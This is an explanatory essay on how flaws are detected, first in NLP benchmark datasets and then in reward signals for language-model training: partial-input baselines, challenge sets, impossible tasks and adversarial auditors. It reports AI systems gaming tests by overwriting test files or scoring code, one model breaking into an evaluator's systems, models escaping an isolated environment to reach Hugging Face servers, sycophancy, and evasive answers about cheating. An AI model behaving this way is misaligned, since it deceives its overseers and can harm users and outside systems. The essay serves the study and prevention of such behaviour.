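If one output in a group of 16 uses an exploit and the other 15 fail, the exploit's training signal is 3.9. If eight of the others solve the problem without it, the signal is only 0.9, and each correct solution gets the same signal. Exploits therefore gain most on problems that the policy can't yet solve. This fits a finding by Deng and colleagues that training on easy problems first made hacking start earlier. They suggest that this order concentrates difficult problems late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the exploit.

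Generating more outputs per prompt also led to earlier hacking, presumably because a rare exploit was more likely to appear. But the initial hacking rate alone was a poor predictor of timing, and some policies that hacked more at the start took longer to produce hacks in half of their outputs. Reinforcing a hack on one problem could also make hacks more likely on others.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports a similar pattern without any training. Three models played series of ten Wordle games, with memory that persisted between games and a hidden way to obtain the solution. The models often needed several games to discover it, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again.

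An exploit must appear before it can spread, so it leaves examples that people can inspect. Anyone who watched the boat circle the lagoon could see something was wrong, and OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented it. Developers can also look for exploits before training begins. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a separate "hack agent" that searched coding environments for exploits. The developers fixed the flaws it found and reran it until it could no longer exploit any of the environments.

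Examples are useful only if someone reads them and recognises the problem. SNLI's hypotheses were public for three years before the hypothesis-only result appeared. A copied bug fix can look like a legitimate one unless the reader checks the commands that led to it.

Early examples can also draw attention to the wrong behaviour. In a second set of experiments, Deng and colleagues showed the model some of the tests and gave full reward for passing those alone. At first, most of the outputs that exploited this were ordinary attempts that happened to be wrong. Far fewer stored the expected answers, but programs of this kind eventually dominated training. One, written for a grid-colouring problem, returned fixed results for three grid sizes and zero for every other size.

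## How dataset artifacts were found, and how late

Anyone could read SNLI's hypotheses from the day it was released, but the leak is visible only across thousands of them. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) makes the same point about artifacts in general, that people reason about examples one at a time while a model learns any pattern that recurs across them. Someone therefore had to think of a test and run it, which took between a few months and more than two and a half years for seven well-known benchmarks.

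| Benchmark | Task | Release | First published finding | Method | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | Inference between two sentences | 2014 | 2014 | Word-level features | Under 1 year |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Filling in a name missing from a news summary | 2015 | June 2016 | Reading examples, simple classifier | About 1 year |
| VQA | Answering questions about images | 2015 | 2016 | Analysis of trained models | About 1 year |
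| SNLI | Inference between two sentences | August 2015 | March 2018 | Hypothesis-only baseline | 2 years 7 months |
| ROC Stories | Choosing the ending of a short story | 2016 | 2017 | Endings-only classifier | About 1 year |
| MultiNLI | Inference between two sentences | 2017 | March 2018 | Hypothesis-only baseline | About 1 year |
| Argument reasoning | Choosing the assumption behind an argument | August 2017 | July 2019 | Partial-input baseline, mirrored test set | 1 year 11 months |

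A benchmark's release is the first public version of the paper that introduced it, and delays calculated from years alone are approximate. Some dates also depend on what counts as a finding or a release. MultiNLI circulated in 2017 but was not formally published until 2018, the same year as the finding. Rudinger and colleagues had already reported stereotypes in SNLI's hypotheses in 2017, and *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) cites an unpublished course project that had independently found the leak.

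The quickest discovery came in 2014, the same year the SICK dataset was released. According to Gururangan and colleagues, Lai and Hockenmaier showed in a paper for SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, that negation and word overlap strongly predicted SICK's labels.

### Partial-input baselines

In Feng and colleagues' description of a partial-input baseline, the researcher chooses which part of the input to keep, removes the rest from the training and test examples, trains a new model from scratch on what remains, and scores it on the reduced test set. The score to beat is the one obtained by always giving the most common label.

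Poliak and colleagues ran this test on ten inference datasets, using a neural sentence classifier given only the hypotheses. The MultiNLI figures below are for the MultiNLI development set because the test labels were not public.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers writing to fit a label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Crowd workers writing to fit a label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
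| SPR | Conversion from another dataset | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Automatic pairing, human labels | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Automatic pairing, human labels | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | Conversion from another dataset | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| ADD-1 | Automatic pairing, human labels | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | Automatic pairing, human labels | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| DPR | Conversion from another dataset | 50.0% | 50.0% |
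| MPE | Automatic pairing, human labels | 42.4% | 42.4% |

The model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. Its gains relative to that baseline were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which people were asked to write hypotheses.

A high hypothesis-only score can reflect real knowledge as well as flaws in the dataset. On SPR, which tests whether a participant in an event had some property, such as being sentient, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%. But part of its success came from real-world knowledge that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. FN+ has a clearer flaw. Its makers produced many of the false hypotheses by swapping in unsuitable words, which gave sentences like "That is the way the system creations". The model seems to have learned to associate bad grammar with "not entailed".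 In a sample of 50 hypotheses that it correctly labelled as not entailed, only 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of those it correctly labelled as entailed.

The test requires one training run of a small model and no new labels. Gururangan and colleagues got similar results on SNLI from logistic regression over short sequences of words and characters, a method much older than the dataset. In 2009, Bill MacCartney had used a simple bag-of-words model to gauge the difficulty of earlier inference datasets. SNLI's creators could have run a hypothesis-only baseline before releasing the dataset.

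Researchers at DeepMind built the CNN/Daily Mail dataset automatically by deleting a name from a news article's bullet-point summary and asking the model to recover it from the article. They replaced every name with a numbered marker to prevent one shortcut they foresaw, answering from general knowledge. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, suspected that the original comparison systems were weak. They built a conventional classifier from eight kinds of feature, such as how often a name occurs and whether the words beside it match those around the gap. It scored 67.9% on the CNN questions, compared with 63.8% for the best neural network in the original paper.

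Chen and colleagues also read a small sample of questions by hand. They concluded that most of the last 20% were close to unanswerable because the automatic tools had confused who was who. The benchmark was therefore easier than people had realised, but scoring much above 80% was nearly impossible. All of this could have been done in 2015, but it took people who knew the older methods well and were patient enough to read the data.

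### A release-day check that missed the cues

The argument reasoning benchmark suggests that checking at release would not have been enough, because its creators did check. Each question gives a claim (Google is not a harmful monopoly) and a reason (people can choose not to use Google). The model must choose which of two assumptions, called warrants, connects them. In this example, the options are that other search engines don't redirect to Google or that they all do.

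Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017), in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, tested a language model that was given only the two warrants. Crowd workers had written each correct warrant by editing the wrong one, which might have left it slightly less coherent, so the model picked the less probable of the two. It scored 61.7% on the development questions but only chance, 50.0%, on the test questions. Habernal and colleagues concluded that a system could not solve the task from words and phrases alone.

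Their paper contained another clue. When they doubled the training data by adding a copy of each question with the opposite claim and the answers swapped, the neural models did no better than guessing. They thought the models probably couldn't distinguish a claim from its negation.

Two years later, Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, trained BERT on the task. Its best run reached 77%, three points below the average for people without training in reasoning. They distrusted the result because the questions don't supply the background knowledge needed to answer them. When they trained BERT on the warrants alone, its best run still reached 71%.

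They then added a mirrored copy of every test question, with the claim negated and the answers swapped, so that each word in the warrants was as common in right answers as in wrong ones. BERT's best run fell to 53% and its average to 50%. The earlier models had probably failed on the doubled training data of 2017 because it, too, removed the cues they had been using.

The mirrored test is the stronger evidence, because a good score on warrants alone shows only that cues exist. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also notes this limit, which applies to all partial-input baselines. The 77% and 71% scores are also the best of 20 runs on a test set of 444 questions. The medians were closer, at 71.2% and 67.5%.

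The strongest single cue was "not". When only one warrant contained the word, that warrant was correct 61% of the time across the whole dataset, but only 52% of the time on the test questions. BERT must have relied on subtler combinations of words, which the simple language model of 2017 could not find. A partial-input baseline may score at chance simply because its model is too weak.

### Challenge sets

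Partial-input baselines can't detect a cue that lies in the relation between two sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models used three cues of this kind:

- Lexical overlap: the premise entails any hypothesis made from its own words. By this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" would entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: the premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced".
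- Constituent: the premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

To test for these rules, McCoy and colleagues built a challenge set called HANS. For each rule, they wrote five sentence templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 examples from each template. They chose the vocabulary to make every sentence plausible, so a model couldn't reject a hypothesis for being absurd.

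They trained four models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS. Every model scored at least 93% on examples where the rules give the right answer. The last three columns below show accuracy on examples where the rules give the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50%, because HANS has only two labels.

| Model | MultiNLI test | Lexical overlap fails | Subsequence fails | Constituent fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
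| DAM | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Scores this far below chance are more informative than scores near it, because they mean that the models answered "entailment" almost every time, as the rules predict. The difficulty of the sentences can't explain this pattern, because three linguists averaged 97% on a sample. Crowd workers scored only 76%, but they were about equally accurate whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%).

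The training data had favored the rules. MultiNLI's training set has 2,158 examples that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could learn a second shortcut for them and keep the first.

HANS was cheap. The researchers paid about 200 crowd workers $2 each, and a program generated the sentences. The main requirement was linguistic expertise, since someone had to guess the rules and then design sentences for which those rules and real inference give different answers. DAM and ESIM already existed in 2017, so someone who suspected the right rules could have run this test when MultiNLI came out. The result doesn't show whether models also use rules that nobody suspected.

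### Inserted distractor sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested models on SQuAD, a 2016 benchmark of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The answer is always a phrase in the paragraph. The best system scored 84.7 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, and people scored 91.2. Jia and Liang suspected that the models mostly looked for a sentence resembling the question, so they added such a sentence to the end of each paragraph. They made it in four steps:

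1. Change the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign television.
2. Choose a false answer of the same type as the true one, in this case "Central Park".
3. Turn the altered question and the false answer into a statement, using about 50 hand-written rules. This gives "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
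4. Have five crowd workers correct the grammar and three more reject any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the true answer.

The full method tries each approved sentence on the model and keeps the one that lowers its F1 score the most. Across sixteen published models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The method was developed without twelve of these models, so it was not tuned to their weaknesses.

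A simpler version inserts one randomly chosen approved sentence and requires no access to any model. It lowered the same average to about 47, while people's scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2. SQuAD's creators could have published such a test set alongside the original one. They already had a model to run on it, the logistic regression baseline from SQuAD's release paper. That baseline is one of the sixteen models, and its score fell from 50.4 to 30.4. Making the test set required the rules and crowd workers, with up to eight people working on each sentence.

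Distractors and challenge sets can show that a trained model relies on a shortcut, but not whether the dataset, the model's design or both caused it. A partial-input baseline tests the data instead.

### Cheap checks and late suspicions

An optimist could point out that the checks were easy to run. They didn't require the cooperation of a model's developers, because the datasets were public and anyone could train a comparable system. Other groups also reproduced the main findings quickly. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues, Poliak and colleagues, and Tsuchiya all published the hypothesis-only result for SNLI, working separately and with different classifiers. Samuel Bowman, one of SNLI's creators, co-wrote the Gururangan paper, so dataset builders did not simply resist the criticism.

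The method also spread to other tasks. Poliak and colleagues were inspired by ROC Stories, where Schwartz and colleagues had reached the best score in 2017 by ignoring the story and classifying the writing style of the two endings. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) describes reading-comprehension models that beat the best published systems on several datasets when given only part of the input.

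On a pessimistic reading, the delays are worse because the checks took so little work. The best published accuracy on SNLI had climbed from 78.2% to 89.3% by the time the leak appeared in print, and no one could tell from the scores alone how much of that came from cues. MultiNLI's creators collected it by the same procedure before anyone had published the problem. The scores would have kept looking plausible if no one had checked, and every check began with someone who already suspected something. Chen and colleagues doubted a set of baselines, Niven and Kao doubted a surprisingly good score, and McCoy and colleagues had a linguistic theory about which mistakes to expect.

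Both readings assume that the checks work when someone runs them. Feng and colleagues showed that a partial-input baseline can miss even a trivial artifact. In one constructed version of SNLI, they added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, and the pair of code words determined the label. For example, A and B meant entailment, A and F meant contradiction, and A and D meant neutral. Each code word appears in one pair for each label, so neither code word alone reveals the label, but a model that sees both sentences can reach 100% accuracy without understanding either.

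They also found a natural example. BERT scored 70.1% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the premise. The extra word let it solve 15% of the examples that had counted as "hard" because hypothesis-only models failed on them. For example, given the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the premise noun "camera", it correctly answered "contradiction", probably because children in photo captions tend to smile at cameras.

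Some of that 15% may be legitimate. In another of their examples, the hypothesis is "A boy is playing with toys" and the added word is "train", which is fair evidence that the two sentences match. But other datasets also support the general point. Lai and Hockenmaier published SICK's cues, some of which depend on comparing the two sentences. Four years later, SICK still passed Poliak and colleagues' test, with a score identical to the majority baseline. SWAG's creators chose the multiple-choice benchmark's wrong answers to fool partial-input and other simple classifiers, but BERT still solved it easily.

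This weakens the optimistic reading more than the pessimistic one. A developer whose dataset passes a quick check has ruled out one kind of flaw, and only for models as strong as the one used in the check. Feng and colleagues add that nobody could list every way to cheat, since a complete set of tests would amount to a rule-based solution to the task.

### Artifacts that nobody has found

The table of delays has a further bias, because it can include only artifacts that somebody found. Suppose an artifact has the same chance of discovery in every month, with an average wait of $\tau$ years, and that researchers lose interest in a benchmark after $T$ years. The average delay $D$ among the artifacts they do find is

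$$\mathbb{E}[D\mid D\le T]=\tau-\frac{T}{e^{T/\tau}-1}.$$

Let $T$ be four years. If the average wait is one year, researchers find 98% of artifacts, with an average delay of 0.9 years. If the average wait is ten years, they find only 33%, but the average delay among those is 1.9 years. The delays in the table average a little over one year, between these two averages, and seven cases are far too few to tell whether researchers eventually find most artifacts or never find most of them.

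These dates also cover only the first flaw found in each dataset. HANS documented another in MultiNLI eleven months after the hypothesis-only result, and in 2026 Ravuru and Srivastava were still cataloguing surface patterns in the same data. Even the simple follow-up question of whether models that see both sentences rely on the hypothesis cues stayed open for years. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) reports that Srikanth and Rudinger asked it in 2022.

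Newer audits keep finding kinds of flaws that earlier audits had not looked for. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) examined benchmarks that test a model's use of software tools and defined six classes of defect. Two of them, "phantom effects" and "partial effects", appeared in none of the earlier audit schemes it surveyed. For example, in MedAgentBench, a benchmark built on medical records, one command reports success to the agent without changing any record, and the grader scores the message instead of the record.

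### Audits of current benchmarks

SNLI showed why benchmark builders should run trivial baselines before release, but some still don't. For tests of AI agents, the simplest baseline is an agent that does nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran this baseline on τ-bench, in which agents handle customers' requests to an airline or a shop by updating a database. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that returned empty responses therefore passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o passed only 35% of the airline tasks.

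Zhu and colleagues audited ten popular agent benchmarks. In seven, tasks could be passed without the intended skill or were impossible even with it. Seven, though not all the same ones, had scoring that did not reliably indicate success. On SWE-Lancer, a software engineering benchmark, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving any tasks. Other flaws lowered scores. In one section of OSWorld, a test of computer use, 13 of 46 tasks had broken because the websites they used had changed, which no check on release day could have found.

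The do-nothing test requires no model, so cost can't explain its absence. The flaw also remained in circulation after it was published. In September 2026, fourteen months after that audit, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reported that an empty run still passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks in the released τ-bench.

Testing a model on an image benchmark without the images is a closer counterpart to the hypothesis-only baseline. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, which has questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. In *Watch Before You Answer* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered between 58% and 63% of the questions on three video benchmarks without the video. As with SPR, some of this success reflects real knowledge, and some may come from benchmark questions that leaked into the training data. Either way, a high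 score on these benchmarks is poor evidence that a model can interpret images or video.

The same measurements show that a clean result may not hold for later models. Without the video, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53%, 53% and 61% on the three video benchmarks, and its successor scored higher on all three. Questions that once required the video may stop requiring it as language models learn more, much as the warrants-only check failed to reveal the shortcut in 2017 but revealed it with BERT.

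Some benchmark builders now test models with part of the input removed and report the results in the paper that releases the benchmark. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) introduces a Polish vision-language benchmark and reports tests without the image and then without the question. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) presents a benchmark on which open models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions with the image and 5% to 9% without it.

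MMStar is the most instructive case, because its creators removed questions that language models could answer without the image, and others have since audited the result. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) ran three models on its 1,500 questions with and without the images. The models' average accuracy was the same both ways on 20.2% of the questions. Many such ties arise by chance. When the researchers shuffled the image-free scores among the questions, 17.0% still tied, so the excess is 3.2 percentage points. It is concentrated in mathematics and science, where background knowledge could plausibly replace the picture. Only 26 of the tied questions were answered correctly by all three models without the image.

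Filtering seems to have removed most of the questions that don't need the image, at least for these models. But this result depends on how often the models guess. GPT-5 nano gave no readable answer to 67.5% of the questions when the image was missing, compared with 10.3% when it was present. *Watch Before You Answer* found that models that refuse to answer without the video will often answer after a slight change to the prompt, so a benchmark can appear to pass the check only because the model didn't guess.

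## How reward exploits are found during and after training

A partial-input baseline removes something that a task requires and tests whether the score survives. If a hypothesis-only classifier beats guessing, for example, the dataset leaks information about the answers. A close counterpart in reinforcement learning is to give an agent a task that nobody can complete honestly, because a passing score then reveals a flaw in the scoring.

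### Tasks that cannot be passed honestly

The LessWrong post *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* describes a simple way to detect reward exploits. A coding agent must write a function that sorts lists of numbers and passes tests of correctness and speed. The agent can read and edit everything in its workspace, including the tests. The experimenters control the time limit, and at 0.1 milliseconds no honest solution is fast enough, so any pass at that limit must come from an exploit. Lowering the limit in steps also shows whether agents start to cheat while an honest solution is still possible.

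This check needs no labelled examples of cheating and no judgement about what the agent intended. Developers can run it on an existing model before training, on saved versions of the policy during training, or on the finished model afterwards. But they should not reward success on the impossible tasks. Every honest attempt at them fails, so if a single attempt succeeded through an exploit, the training method that Deng and colleagues used would reinforce it as strongly as it can reinforce any output.

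Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally ran a test of this kind. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the institute misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. One model responded by writing code and running it on an outside service to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

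If a model passes none of the impossible tasks, that is weak evidence that the scoring is sound, because the model may not be capable enough to find a flaw. The warrants-only check on the argument reasoning benchmark missed a flaw for the same reason in 2017. The cheating rate on impossible tasks can also overstate the rate in ordinary work, where an agent often has an honest solution available. Impossible tasks also need a definite pass mark. A request for advice has no impossible version, so this method would not reveal that a chatbot flatters its users.

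### Attacking the scoring before training

Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking sorts detection methods into monitoring during training, safeguards while a model is in use, and audits afterwards. Developers can also attack the scoring procedure before any policy trains against it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the flaws behind past incidents of reward hacking in agent benchmarks into eight recurring patterns and turns these into a checklist for benchmark designers. It also introduces BenchJack, a system that directs coding agents to look for exploits in a benchmark. The same approach suits training environments, which often use similar tasks and tests.

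An audit like this can find a flaw before it does any harm. It is most likely to find flaws that resemble past ones, because its patterns come from past incidents. Its success also depends on how well the auditing agents find exploits compared with the policy that will later train for thousands of steps in the same environment.

### A second score kept out of training

Once training begins, developers can score the same outputs with a second measure that doesn't influence the policy. Gao and colleagues used the gold reward for this. For code, developers can use a stricter set of tests. If the training score keeps rising while the second score stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting a flaw in the training score.

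EleutherAI tracked the difference between the rewards from an insecure checker and a secure one during its coding runs. The difference mixes two things:

$$\text{reward gap}=\text{share of exploits}+\text{share of honest errors that only the secure checker catches}.$$

A program with an ordinary bug can pass weak tests and fail strong ones, and it adds as much to the gap between the two pass rates as a program that tampers with the tests. The change in the gap during training is therefore more informative than its size, although the share of programs with ordinary bugs can change too. In EleutherAI's runs, the gap grew about five times more slowly than the policy learned to earn reward, so there was no sudden increase to serve as a warning.

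A second score does not reveal an exploit that inflates both scores. A fix copied from a project's later history passes both the visible and the hidden tests because the code is correct. Two reward models trained on the same preference data are likely to share a bias toward jargon. And once developers use the second score to decide which version of a model to keep, they are optimizing for it too.

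Reading an agent's work may be enough to catch blatant cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025) modified problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of coding problems, to give agents many ways to get around the tests. A language model that judged the agents' work detected unambiguous cheating well, and adding held-out tests improved detection very little.

### Reading outputs with suspicious scores

METR found the exploits described in its 2025 report partly by investigating scores that looked too high. It also had a language model flag suspicious runs, which its staff reviewed by hand, throwing out many false positives. METR had tested the tasks on people and AI agents before using them, to make them hard to cheat on, but the newest models still modified scoring code and obtained the reference answers.

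During training, the equivalent is to read outputs whenever the reward jumps. In the Alignment Forum post *Steering RL Training*, a small Qwen model rewarded for solving programming problems learned to overwrite the function that tested its solutions. It did so within about 80 to 100 training steps in every run, and afterwards it used the exploit 79% of the time. The reward curve alone would have suggested that the model was getting better at programming, but a handful of outputs read at that point would have shown the same trick repeatedly.

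Reading a policy's outputs can reveal an exploit only after the policy has produced it, so this method works during and after training but not before. It suits exploits that raise the score sharply. It is much less useful for detecting a slow drift towards longer or more flattering answers, because each batch of outputs looks much like the last.

Asking a model whether it cheated takes less effort than reading its work, but AISI found the answers unreliable. Models did not consistently acknowledge attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half of the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, because they often admitted the action but called it permitted. Any monitor also becomes less useful if training rewards the policy for evading it.

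### Sudden changes and anomaly detection

Early experiments gave developers a reason to doubt that more capable agents would behave as harmlessly as weaker ones. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt (2022) trained policies on flawed rewards in several simulated environments. They varied the size of each policy's network, how finely it could control its actions, how noisy its observations were and how long it trained. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones.

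In some cases the change was abrupt. One traffic simulation, similar to the one Laidlaw and colleagues used, also rewarded average speed instead of short commutes. Smaller networks learned to merge a car into the motorway traffic, but larger ones learned to stop it on the slip road, which kept the other cars moving fast. Pan and colleagues called such changes phase transitions. A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had no reason to expect the larger ones to stop the car.

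They then set a task in which a detector receives a trusted policy and an unknown one, and has to decide whether the unknown one is misbehaving. Their detectors measured how much the two policies' action probabilities differed. A common measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 50%. The detectors reached nearly 90% on some tasks, but each one scored below 60% on at least one other task.

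Comparing action probabilities can flag a policy that differs from the trusted one because it is better. The method also needs a trusted policy competent enough to serve as a standard. In RLHF, developers can usually use the reference policy, but they train because they want different behaviour from it. Anomaly detection can run during or after training and can flag an exploit that nobody has thought of, but it can't show whether the flagged behaviour is bad.

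### An auditor trained against a hacker

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a detector that learns from exploits generated to train it. Two models train against each other while the reward model stays fixed. The Hacker is a language model that learns to write high-scoring responses that evade detection. The Auditor is a small classifier that estimates whether a response is genuine. Its input is the feature vector $h$ that the reward model computes just before it produces a score, rather than the text of the response.

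To train the Auditor, the researchers needed examples of exploits, and not every high-scoring response is one. They therefore compared each Hacker response with the preferred and rejected responses to the same prompt. With subscripts $w$, $l$ and $h$ for preferred, rejected and Hacker responses, and leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, they computed

$$G=\max\left(0,\frac{r_h-r_w}{|r_w-r_l|}\right),\qquad C=\cos\big(h_h-h_l,\;h_w-h_l\big),\qquad S=(1-C)\,G.$$

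$G$ measures how far the Hacker's score exceeds that of the response people preferred. $C$ measures whether the Hacker improved on the rejected response in the same direction as the preferred one did. Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, so that $G=2$. If $C$ is 0.9, the Hacker's response looks like a stronger version of the preferred one, and $S$ is 0.2. If $C$ is 0.1, the Hacker's response scored high for some other reason, and $S$ is 1.8. Responses with a high $S$ became the examples of exploits.

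The Hacker's reward was the reward model's score plus a term that fell when the Auditor judged an exploit likely, with a KL penalty to keep the text plausible. The researchers updated the two models in turn and kept a store of past exploits that the Auditor still missed, so that the Auditor would still detect old exploits while learning to detect new ones.

They tested the Auditor on 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses, all of which the reward model had scored highly. The table shows the average score each method gave each group.

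| Method | Genuine responses | Exploits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The reward model's near-tie follows from how the researchers chose the responses. The Auditor's lead over GPT-4 is more interesting because it suggests that the reward model's features contain information about exploits that is lost in its final score. In the researchers' analysis of high-scoring responses, the Auditor's two error rates were 6.8% and 8.6% for sycophancy, 4.4% and 6.8% for length, and 5.6% and 5.2% for gaming code tests.

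The Auditor did worse in a separate comparison, where its average AUC was 0.82. A detector with error rates $a$ and $b$ must have an AUC of at least $(1-a)(1-b)$ on the same data, which averages 0.88 for the rates above. The two sets of results must therefore come from different collections of responses.

The Auditor's flags would also be less reliable when exploits are rare. Half of the responses in the balanced test were exploits, but early in training the share might be 1%. With error rates of about 5%, the Auditor would then flag roughly five genuine responses for every exploit. This is acceptable if people read the flagged responses, which is still far less work than reading every response, but a flag alone would not reliably identify an exploit.

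Beigi and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. The average AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.78 when they dropped $C$ and chose examples only by how far they outscored the preferred response, and to 0.58 when they chose examples at random. So most of the benefit came from choosing examples whose scores were too good, which is also how METR's reviewers found some of their cases.

A more demanding test used the Auditor during ordinary reinforcement learning, where it reduced the reward of any response it flagged. On the language model Llama-3.1-8B, training without the Auditor raised the rate of gaming code tests from 3.8% to 56.9%. With the Auditor, the rate was 18.4%, and the model solved slightly more problems on held-out tests. The Auditor's error rates had been near 5% in the earlier evaluation, but during training the policy could shift toward exploits the Auditor missed. Error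 rates on a fixed set of responses were therefore a poor guide to how much gaming would remain.

An Auditor also mainly detects the kinds of exploit it was trained on. An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected length exploits fairly well, and vice versa, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer between either of these and code gaming was weaker, with AUCs of 0.55 to 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

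Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss exploits that follow the local preference direction or come from faults in the preference data. This matters for the comparison with NLI because annotation artifacts in preference data are such faults. If labellers consistently preferred longer answers, the direction that the Auditor learned to treat as genuine includes greater length. A partial-input baseline or a counterfactual pair is better suited to that problem.

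### Four dated cases

Experiments test whether a method can detect a known exploit, while cases from AI companies show who noticed an exploit in practice and at what stage.

| Case | Dates | Stage at discovery | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | Released April 24–25, 2025; recognised by April 27 | After release | User feedback and OpenAI's internal signals |
| Cheating by o3 on METR's tasks | First results April 16, 2025; detailed report June 5 | After training | High scores, automated flags and manual review |
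| Exploits in Anthropic's coding environments | Reported November 2025 | During training | Researchers measured exploits they had described to the model |
| Hugging Face incident | July 2026 | During an internal evaluation | OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed it |

The GPT-4o case has the most detailed public record. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

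OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model looked good before release, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the release checks measured sycophancy specifically, although people at the company had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

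The trial was in principle a second score, but it was not independent of the first because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had added to the reward. If users rate flattery highly, a flattering model should do well on both. Only the testers, whose judgement did not depend on these ratings, gave a warning.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began returning to the previous version on Monday. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints from users before the reversal. OpenAI responded within two or three days, far sooner than the two years and seven months it took to publish the leak in SNLI. But millions of people had used the model by then,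 whereas a flawed benchmark mostly misled researchers.

METR published preliminary results for o3 in April 2025 but did not publish its detailed report on cheating until seven weeks later. As an outside evaluator, it could establish that the model cheated, but it had no record of when the cheating began during training or which rewards had encouraged it.

Anthropic's researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. They treated hacking as having started once it succeeded in more than 2% of attempts in a training step, and they could compare that point with changes in the model's behaviour elsewhere. They could be this precise because they knew the exploits beforehand. The experiment therefore shows how well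 developers can follow a known exploit through training, but it is poor evidence of how soon they would notice an unknown one.

In the same experiment, after further training with human feedback, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved on programming tasks, so a check that used only chat would have missed the problem.

The Hugging Face incident happened while OpenAI was testing two models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to the LessWrong post *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, the models escaped their isolated environment and reached the test's solutions on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One of the models had not yet been released, so the exploit came to light before that model's release, but only after it had affected another company's systems.

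A habit that develops more slowly can last through several models even when the developer has every log. Several versions of ChatGPT had picked up the goblin and gremlin mentions before OpenAI gave its account of them. MIRI dates that account to April 2026. Like the dates for dataset artifacts, these dates cover only the problems that somebody found.

### What outsiders can check

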